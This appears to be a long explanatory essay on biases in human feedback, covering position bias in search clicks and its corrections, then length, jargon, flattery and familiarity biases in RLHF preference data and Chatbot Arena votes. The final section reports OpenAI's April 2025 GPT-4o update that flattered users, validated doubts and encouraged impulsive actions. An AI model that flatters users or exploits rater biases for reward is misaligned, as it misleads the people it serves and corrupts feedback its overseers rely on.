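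Spreading out the reading times improved the reward model's predictions of which answer the raters preferred. On OASST1, a dataset of conversations rated by volunteers, accuracy rose from about 69 to 75 per cent. On two other datasets it rose from 59 to 63 per cent and from 66 to 74 per cent. The baseline was the original GazeReward, which already used predicted gaze, so these figures do not measure how much gaze adds to the text alone.

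The resemblance to human reading explains little of the gain. When Lee and colleagues made the model use the same width on both sides, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 with separate widths, which is well within the variation between training runs. On one dataset the learned widths were larger on the left. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where an AI system gave the ratings, so the predicted gaze can't have helped there by capturing what the raters looked at. The researchers suggest that spreading the values smooths out noise and makes training more stable, which seems the more likely explanation.

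A more basic limitation for studying bias is that predicted gaze depends only on the text, so two raters who read the same answer get the same predictions even if one of them skipped half of it. The predictions therefore can't show what a particular rater overlooked. They might help a reward model identify which passages usually catch readers' eyes, but training rewards the model for predicting people's choices, including the biased ones. If raters tend to favour answers with an eye-catching opening, a model with predicted gaze data can learn that bias more accurately.

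## Clicks on search results

A search engine can move a result to another place on the page without changing the result itself, then count how many clicks the result gains or loses. This makes web search one of the few cases in which researchers have measured an attention bias in a working system and tried to correct it. Search companies have good reason to correct it, since many of them train their rankers, the models that put results in order, on past clicks. They use clicks because expert ratings are expensive and clicks are free.

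### What people looked at and what they clicked

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the second phase, some students saw Google's normal ranking, some saw it with the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results in reverse order. None of the students suspected a manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. Only 16 students in this phase had usable eye recordings.

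Students' clicks depended on both relevance and position. Reversing the results moved the average position of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did pass over poor results to reach better ones further down. In the normal and swapped conditions together, when the judges preferred the top result to the second, students who clicked only one of the two chose the top one 34 times out of 36. When the judges preferred the second result, they still chose the top one 15 times out of 24. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports p = 0.003 for this difference in each condition, although the test treats every search as independent and each student made several.

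The researchers called this trust bias, on the theory that people trust the search engine to put the best result first. In the first phase, 29 students had looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Before clicking the first result, however, students had looked at the second only 57 per cent of the time. Some of them may have clicked the first result for a simpler reason, that it looked good enough, and never considered the second.

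One way round the problem is to use only the clicks that go against the order on the page. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 81 per cent of the time in the first phase, not far below the 90 per cent agreement between judges. But these preferences always favour the lower result, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the existing order.

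### The examination model

Most corrections instead start from a simple model of how clicks arise:

chance of a click = chance that the person looks at the result × chance that she judges it relevant

The first factor, the examination rate, depends only on the position, and the second, the chance that a result seems relevant to someone who looks at it, depends only on the result. Suppose people look at the top position 90 per cent of the time and at the second 45 per cent of the time. Result A is on top and has a 0.4 chance of seeming relevant. Result B is second and has a 0.6 chance. People then click A in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of searches and B in 0.45 × 0.6 = 27 per cent. A naive learner, which ranks results by raw click rate, keeps the worse result on top. Dividing each click rate by the examination rate gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which ranks B above A, the right order.

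If the engine had started with B on top, people would have clicked B in 54 per cent of searches and A in 18 per cent, and the naive learner would have kept B there. Either order produces clicks that seem to confirm it. With these examination rates, a worse result stays on top as long as it is more than half as relevant as the one below. As with the peanut shopper, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Replacing the ranker may not help either, because a new model trained on the old one's clicks may inherit and reinforce its bias (*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, 2025).

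### Measuring attention by swapping results

The correction requires the examination rates, which may be impossible to estimate from ordinary click logs. When A always comes first and B always second, the same clicks would arise if people looked at both positions 90 per cent of the time and B's relevance were only 0.3. More generally, one cannot separate attention from preference using choices alone.

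To test the two accounts, the engine can swap A into second place for a small random share of searches. If clicks on A fall from 36 to 18 per cent, the position must be the cause, because A is the same page and the searches were chosen at random. That would mean people look at the second position half as often as the first. Under the other account, clicks on A would stay at 36 per cent. This test gives only the ratio between the rates at which people look at the two positions, but the ratio is enough to rank the results, because multiplying every rate by the same number doesn't change their order.

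*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that swaps are sufficient if they link all the positions in a chain, with one result moving between first and second place, another between second and third, and so on. Not every result has to appear in every position. Without swaps, a learner can compare similar results that appeared in different positions, provided that similar pages really are about equally relevant. Similar pages are harder to find when the learner uses more features to describe each page.

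### Inverse-propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built a training method called inverse-propensity weighting on the examination model. It counts each click as 1 divided by the examination rate, or propensity, of its position. In the example, a click on the top result counts as 1.11 and a click on the second as 2.22. Over 1,000 searches, A's 360 clicks count as 400 and B's 270 as 600. A person who would judge a result relevant looks at it with probability p and adds 1/p to its count if she does, so on average she adds 1, wherever the result appeared.

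Because the weights apply to individual clicks, the ranker can learn from queries that occur only once. It learns which page features tend to occur with heavily weighted clicks. Given enough data, mistaken clicks don't change the final ranking, as long as people who look at a result click by mistake at the same rate in every position.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo dataset in which people had rated the results. The simulated users looked at the tenth result 10 per cent of the time, and about a third of their clicks fell on irrelevant results. The naive learner did better than the weighted learner when there were few clicks, but it hardly improved as it received more. The weighted learner kept improving and approached the quality of a ranker trained directly on the human ratings.

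They then tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one drawn at random from the first 21 positions, to estimate how often users examined each position. Users examined the least-viewed position about 12 per cent as often as the top one. They trained rankers on 21 days of ordinary clicks, about 7,200 in total, and compared them by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers into one list and records which ranker's results get more clicks. Against the naive ranker, the weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, it won on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83. The test is better evidence than the simulation because it involved real users, but it covered only one small site.

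### Results from large commercial logs

The Chinese search company Baidu has released logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used this data to compare rankers trained with several corrections for position bias, including inverse-propensity weighting, with rankers trained without correction. Position bias was strong by all four methods used to estimate it. The corrections consistently made the rankers better at predicting clicks but brought the rankings little or no closer to the experts' ratings.

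Some corrections for click bias made language models trained from scratch as rankers perform worse. The best model scored 8.48 with no correction and 7.45 with inverse-propensity weighting, on a measure that gives more credit for placing good results near the top. A random order scored about 6.7. One correction did raise a weaker model's score, though, from 7.25 to 7.46.

Better click prediction is poor evidence of better ranking, because a model can predict clicks well just by knowing that people click near the top. The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Hager and colleagues suggest that experts and users may want different things from a search. They also note that the clicks came from the ten results people saw, while the experts rated results from the top thousand candidates, many of them presumably much worse. Given these differences, the findings show that removing a large,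 well-measured bias need not produce a noticeably better ranking, but they don't prove that the corrections misjudged what users wanted.

In 2025, Hager and colleagues identified another difficulty, which affects a popular correction called the two-tower model. This model adds a score for the result to a score for its position, predicts clicks from the sum, and discards the position score after training. Suppose the company's old ranker used information about which websites were reliable, and the new model lacks that information. The reliable sites are mostly at the top, where they attract clicks, and the new model attributes those clicks to position. In simulations, these errors grew as the old ranker's order became more fixed. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the errors except when the order never varied, but it did not correct those that came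 from the model itself.

More recent reports are favourable but come from the developers of the methods. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) tests a two-stage correction on the Baidu logs and other datasets. The correction needs neither examination rates nor random swaps. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), by the method's developer, reports that it outperforms earlier corrections, but also warns that choosing a model's settings by raw clicks can select a worse ranker, since those clicks have the same bias. The 2025 work on positional bias in logged data used a language model to estimate examination rates. The resulting ranker matched the existing one on the standard measure and beat it by about 2 per cent on a weighted one, but live tests are still to come. On this evidence, position bias in commercial search is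 measurable, but the benefit of correcting it is much less certain than the early simulations implied.

### Where the correction fails

Inverse-propensity weighting becomes unreliable for results that people rarely see, and it can't help results that nobody has seen. In the example, B's 270 clicks in 1,000 searches could vary by about 14 through chance, so the estimate of its relevance is 0.60, give or take 0.03. If people looked at its position only 1 per cent of the time, B would get about six clicks, each counting as 100, and the estimate would be 0.60, give or take 0.24. The usual remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum examination rate, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias against results far down the page. In the Yahoo simulations, overestimating how often people looked at low positions was fairly harmless, but underestimating it could do real damage.

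Trust in the search engine causes a different kind of error because it changes people's judgement as well as where they look. Suppose A, the top result, has a true relevance of 0.4 and B, the second, has 0.6. Suppose also that people who look at A click it 40 per cent of the time even when it is irrelevant, but don't trust B in this way. Someone who looks at A then clicks it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Even with the correct examination rates, the weighted learner estimates A's relevance at 0.64 and B's at 0.60, so it ranks A above B even though B is more relevant.

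Swaps do not fully solve this, because the right weight for a position depends on the page. Moving A to second place would cut its clicks from 57.6 to 18 per cent, a ratio of 3.2, although people look at the top position only twice as often as the second. For a page with a relevance of 0.9, the ratio would be about 2.1, because most people who looked at it would click in either position.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes subtracting the clicks that an irrelevant result would get in the same position before rescaling. In the top position, an irrelevant result would get clicks 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of the time. Subtracting this leaves A with 21.6 per cent out of a possible 54, which gives the correct relevance of 0.4. This correction requires two numbers for every position instead of one. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual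 Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the estimate stays biased if those numbers are inaccurate.

The examination model can also fail on pages that aren't simple lists. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) analyses eye-tracking data from carousels, rows of items that people scroll sideways. The carousels were in random order, so items in different rows should have been equally appealing on average. Even among items people had looked at, the chance of a click differed between some positions, which the model rules out.

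Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) point out in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* that corrections also usually assume an average user. Suppose half the users are patient and look at the second result 80 per cent of the time, while the other half look at it 10 per cent of the time. The average is 45 per cent, but eight out of nine people who look at the result are patient users, so its weighted clicks mainly reflect what they like.

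Visual features are harder to correct for than position, because an engine can't always change how a result looks without changing what people learn from it. A photograph on a recipe attracts attention, and it also shows the dish. If the engine removes the photograph at random and clicks fall, some people may have overlooked the recipe and others may no longer be able to tell that they would like it. Visual features are still worth including in a model, since Hager and colleagues mention a team that improved its ranking of the Baidu data by also modelling the height of each result on the screen and its type of media.

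Without such experiments, the learner has to find similar results that the engine displayed in different ways. Ten positions, three heights and two kinds of device already make 60 combinations, and enough similar results have to appear in more than one combination to link them all. If videos always appear in tall boxes and text always in short ones, the clicks cannot show whether people prefer videos or just notice tall boxes.

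## Preference datasets, reward models and chat assistants

A search engine can test for position bias by moving a result, but companies that train chat assistants usually start from comparisons people have already made, in which the longer answer was often also the more complete one. It is fairly easy to find out which features raters favoured, but much harder to tell whether they were right to favour them. A rater who picks a numbered list because it makes a recipe easier to follow has made no mistake, but the same format can make a thin answer look thorough.

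### Length and formatting

Length was one of the first such patterns to cause concern. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that when they trained language models with RLHF, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a rule that scored only length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers measured improvement using another language model, which may also have been biased toward long answers.

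Long answers usually contain more information, so a correlation between length and preference doesn't prove a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length and four other features by using matched pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Both answers in each pair were therefore rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting would roughly cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

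The researchers compared these judgments with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on lists. Both the models and people chose the list in about nine pairs out of ten.

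The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from people, which leaves the question of why people prefer them. A list is easier to scan than a paragraph with the same content, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a rater who only means to scan the answers would prefer it too. Researchers could find out more by having people use the answers, for example to carry out a task or explain an argument afterwards, and checking whether those who read the list did better. Until then, the preference for lists looks more like the cafeteria customer's cake than the shopper's peanuts.

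Jargon is a different case. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. The raters need not have been dazzled by it. Answers with technical terms may simply have come with more expertise, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon in matched pairs, people liked it less than the training data suggested. Here the raters may have made no error at all, and the reward model mistook something that accompanies good answers for something that makes them good. (Skywork also mixes several sources, and not all of its labels come from people.)

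A reward model can also turn a slight preference in the data into a consistent one. A rater who prefers jargon 54.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 0.18, still picks the plain answer 46 times in 100. But a reward model that gives jargon an extra 0.18 points will score the jargon higher in every pair where all else is equal. The share of pairs a model gets "wrong" is therefore a poor measure of how much weight it gives the feature.

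The weight matters once training begins. Recall that RLHF penalises a language model for drifting from its starting point. If λ (lambda) is the strength of that penalty, ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / λ)

With λ = 0.1, an extra 0.18 points multiplies the odds of the jargon-filled answer by exp(1.8), or about six. The assistant would end up talking like a specialist even though the raters were nearly indifferent.

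To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the originally preferred response was marked as better than a version of the rejected response rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (by 17.1), but by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery.

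The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattery less often, so training them against these features moved their choices away from those of the people they were supposed to imitate. The method removes whatever its designer lists as a bias, whether or not the raters would agree.

The models and the people chose the flattering answer at broadly similar rates but disagreed on about 40 per cent of pairs. This is possible because similar rates don't require agreement on particular pairs. Two judges who each choose the flattering answer in 50 out of 100 pairs could disagree on all 100. With three raters per pair, some of the disagreement must also be due to chance.

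The matched pairs also isolate individual features less well than the design suggests. In the example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so the two differ in jargon and content as well as length. Vagueness is hardly a surface feature, since a vague answer contains less information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. This result is a reason for caution about any correction that relies on a language model to spot biased labels, as Horter and colleagues' does.

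### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes typicality bias, a tendency of annotators to favour text that reads the way most text does. This bias is subtler than a preference for length or lists, which are easy to count. The paper attributes it to people's general preference for the familiar and their habit of judging statements that are easy to process to be truer and better.

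To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, assigns to an answer. They then suppose that raters score an answer by

true quality + α × log-probability of the answer under the base model

plus some noise. If α (alpha) is zero, familiarity makes no difference.

To control for true quality, which is hard to measure, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. If α is read as a weight in the Bradley-Terry model, the lower estimate implies that an answer whose words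 are on average 2.7 times as predictable as its rival's would win about 64 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Chance can't explain this result, but the raters weren't necessarily biased, because the comparison controls only for correctness. Two correct answers can still differ in clarity, organisation and relevance to the question, and a base model probably assigns lower probability to a rambling or off-topic answer. If so, some of α reflects a reasonable preference for good writing. A stricter test would paraphrase one answer into more and less predictable versions that readers find equally clear, and show raters a randomly chosen pair.

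Whatever its source, the pattern would make a trained model less varied. Suppose several answers are equally good. Putting the extra term into the formula for ideal training gives each of them a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/λ)

The exponent is greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three equally funny jokes about coffee. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the probabilities become about 97, 3 and 0.2 per cent. This can happen even if raters only slightly prefer the most familiar joke, because training amplifies that preference. Researchers call this mode collapse because the model keeps returning its most likely answer, the mode.

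That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers estimated α from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the estimate refers to an average over tokens, then α for a 20-token joke is 0.57 / 20, or about 0.03, and the exponent is 1.29 instead of 6.7. The three jokes would then have probabilities of about 55, 28 and 17 per cent, which is not a collapse. The effect has the same direction in both cases, but the estimate isn't enough to determine its size.

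The paper is named after its remedy, which is to change the prompt. A user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke, and the most typical reply to that request is a varied set. In creative writing, this increased the diversity of the answers by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which is good evidence that the model could still produce varied answers after training. It is weaker evidence that the raters' preference for the familiar caused the loss of diversity, since the prompt could work just as well if the loss had another cause.

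Asking for many answers may increase variety as much as Verbalized Sampling does. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches on simple questions with many possible answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, a plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent and a reworded version 87.2 per cent. Loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some language models produce more varied text than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, although it acknowledges that training on preferences has tended to reduce variety.

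### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these audits assume that a rating expresses a preference, even if a biased one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers, because they had no opinion and answered out of politeness. People paid to rate a chatbot could do the same.

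Researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated exactly the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. They found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
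| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever came to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misunderstood task or an unread answer | A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 | 1 |

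Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or discount the first category, ask better questions to deal with the second, and repair the task or screen annotators for the third. Only the fourth is the kind of preference a reward model is meant to learn.

The counts are less informative than the categories. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally. They also assigned the categories by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, a result this method nearly guarantees.

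Using a broader measure, they classify 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, about 20 per cent, as inconsistent. But only 65 of those pairs concerned identical answers. In the other 71, the same person had rated different answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, so a 15-point difference in ratings may reflect a real difference in quality.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of requests had essentially the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

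Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference constructed from surface wording. A simpler reading is that the person didn't realise the second request was dangerous, since it sounds a bit like ordinary engineering. She would then resemble the peanut shopper, who has a stable preference but missed a fact. The remedy depends on which reading is right, because explaining the danger would help someone who missed it but do little for someone with no settled view.

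According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from PluriHarms alone and need some explanation.

Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than annotators with above-average inconsistency. If the two groups are the same size, removing the more inconsistent group would raise the overall average harmfulness rating by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

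To count flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11 per cent, and draws from only the inconsistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Some of these flips would happen with any smaller group, especially for requests with average ratings near 50, and the researchers don't report how many verdicts would flip if they divided the annotators at random.

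The analysis also uses a flawed measure of inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among requests drawn at random. Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to appalling. One person rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates all five 90. If their ratings vary equally across everything else, the first person counts as far more inconsistent, although she may have read more carefully. Ratings that are all near the top of the scale also can't vary much, which could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness.

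The finding still counts against the idea that unreliable ratings average out. If the less consistent annotators really are more lenient, including them lowers the ratings no matter how many people take part. The finding doesn't show which group is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their ratings less weight, produces a better reward model.

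Consistency checks, which repeat questions, can expose annotators who answer at random but not those with a steady bias. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will contradict herself less often than a careful one who finds some pairs difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the related case of annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. In their example, though, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

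### The conditions of the work

Raters' judgement may also change with their circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material may begin to favour different answers, for instance those that offer immediate and strong emotional validation. The preprint of 30 September contains a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

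Strain can bias a reward model if it is common among raters and pushes them in the same direction, even if they don't influence one another. Suppose rested raters choose a warm answer over a neutral one half the time, and strained raters choose it 70 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the labels come from strained raters, the warm answer wins 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the warm answer about 0.32 points higher. If a bad week affects many raters at once, their labels also carry less information than the same number of independent labels.

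It is unknown whether strain does this to preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain is about content moderators, who label violent or abusive material, and much less is about people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may move between the two jobs and carry the strain with them. Public datasets usually don't record workers' workload, their breaks, or what they saw earlier in the day.

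Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five predictions, with thresholds for how large an effect must be to count, and a pilot study that looks for signs of the bias in the answers of publicly available models. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only companies have. The pilot can measure how quickly and strongly a model validates its users, but a model could also be very validating because of its instructions, its training text or because well-rested raters ordinarily like warmth, so they draw no conclusions about how any particular model was trained. A company could test the idea more directly by giving the same comparisons to the same people at the start and end of a shift, in random order.

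### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by their scores. A developer could therefore climb the ranking with longer and more elaborately formatted answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described an adjustment called style control, in *Does Style Matter?*

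The adjustment adds terms to the usual formula:

log odds of A beating B = score of A − score of B + (a weight for each style feature × the difference in that feature)

The features are the length of the answer and the number of headings, lists and bold passages in it. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so 200 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. It then estimates the scores and the weights together.

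Suppose two models are equally good, but one usually writes 600 words where the other writes 300. The difference in length, divided by the total, is 300 / 900, or a third. If the weight on length is 1.2, the wordier model gains 0.4 in log odds and wins 60 per cent of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put it about 70 Elo points ahead, while style control attributes the 0.4 to length and ranks the two models equally.

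The calculation can separate style from score only because the style of each model's answers varies. A model that usually writes longer answers sometimes gives the shorter one, and the votes in those cases show how it does without the advantage of length. When Li and colleagues applied the method, length had by far the largest weight. Some small models that presented their answers well, such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

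Style control treats everything correlated with length as style. If an answer is longer because it covers a case that its rival missed, the method removes some of the credit for covering it. Nobody varied the length of the answers at random, the way a search engine can randomise the positions of its results, so the weight on length combines the appeal of length itself with the value of the extra content. Li and colleagues acknowledged that there could be hidden factors of this kind. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people on average slightly preferred the answers without the exaggerated features, which suggests that padding alone may not win many votes and that some of what style control removes is merit. The adjusted ranking is best read as an estimate of which model people would prefer if all of them wrote in the same style.

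With or without the adjustment, the site assumes that each model has a single score. Xing tested that assumption using the cycle condition, under which the log odds must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. The data were 57,477 votes on 64 models, and 31 per cent of the votes were ties. Dropping the ties and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

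Even if every model had a true score, chance would keep the observed log odds from cancelling exactly. Xing therefore fitted the best scores and used them to simulate new votes 2,000 times. In each simulation, Xing measured how much of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations, compared with 4.2 per cent in the real votes. Only about 8 in 1,000 simulations had a share at least as large as the real one (p = 0.008).

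A single score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but the misfit is so small that the scores are still a good summary for ranking chatbots. Using the best-fitting scores in place of the observed vote shares loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for chance, while a vote between evenly matched models carries one bit. The evidence of a misfit is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and no single loop of three models stands out.

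Uneven attention could cause a misfit like this, but so could pooling different kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for code, where model A is 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C. The other half are small talk, where all three are equally good. Everybody judges carefully, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each kind of prompt. Over all the prompts, A beats B and B beats C 69 per cent of the time each. Scores fitted to these two results would imply that A beats C 83 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 74 per cent, because A still wins only half the votes on small talk, however large its advantage in coding.

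Pooling people with different tastes can have the same effect, and no one has made an error in either case. Xing says the result is consistent with limited attention but is not specific evidence for it. Votes on a single prompt from people whose reading times the site had recorded would be better evidence.

The test also cannot detect the bias that style control was built to remove, because a consistent preference for a format satisfies the cycle condition.

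### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it strikingly sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

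OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its training data was. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company said user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

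OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release.

The incident shows that an assistant can become noticeably worse while measures of approval look fine. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings teaches a model to agree, and a trial that measures whether users like the model will then count the agreement as an improvement. The incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from training on the thumbs data, because OpenAI published no comparison in which it removed that data and kept the other changes. OpenAI, which knows most about the incident, said only that the data probably amplified the flattery. The users who press a thumb are also a self-selected minority, and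 their tastes may differ from those of users who don't.

Other evidence makes the explanation more plausible. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the flattering answer only about half the time, but they were judging replies to questions the researchers had generated. People are presumably more swayed by flattery of their own opinions, and users who give a thumbs up or down are rating replies to themselves.

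In 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the effects of flattering chat models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, and in one of them participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

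Someone who asks a chat assistant whether she treated a friend badly usually wants to know. If she rates an answer higher because it told her what she hoped to hear, her rating is a poor guide to whether the answer helped. She could give a better rating a month later, when she knows how things turned out with the friend. People plainly enjoyed such answers, though, and some may have wanted comfort more than advice, so for them the higher rating may reflect taste.
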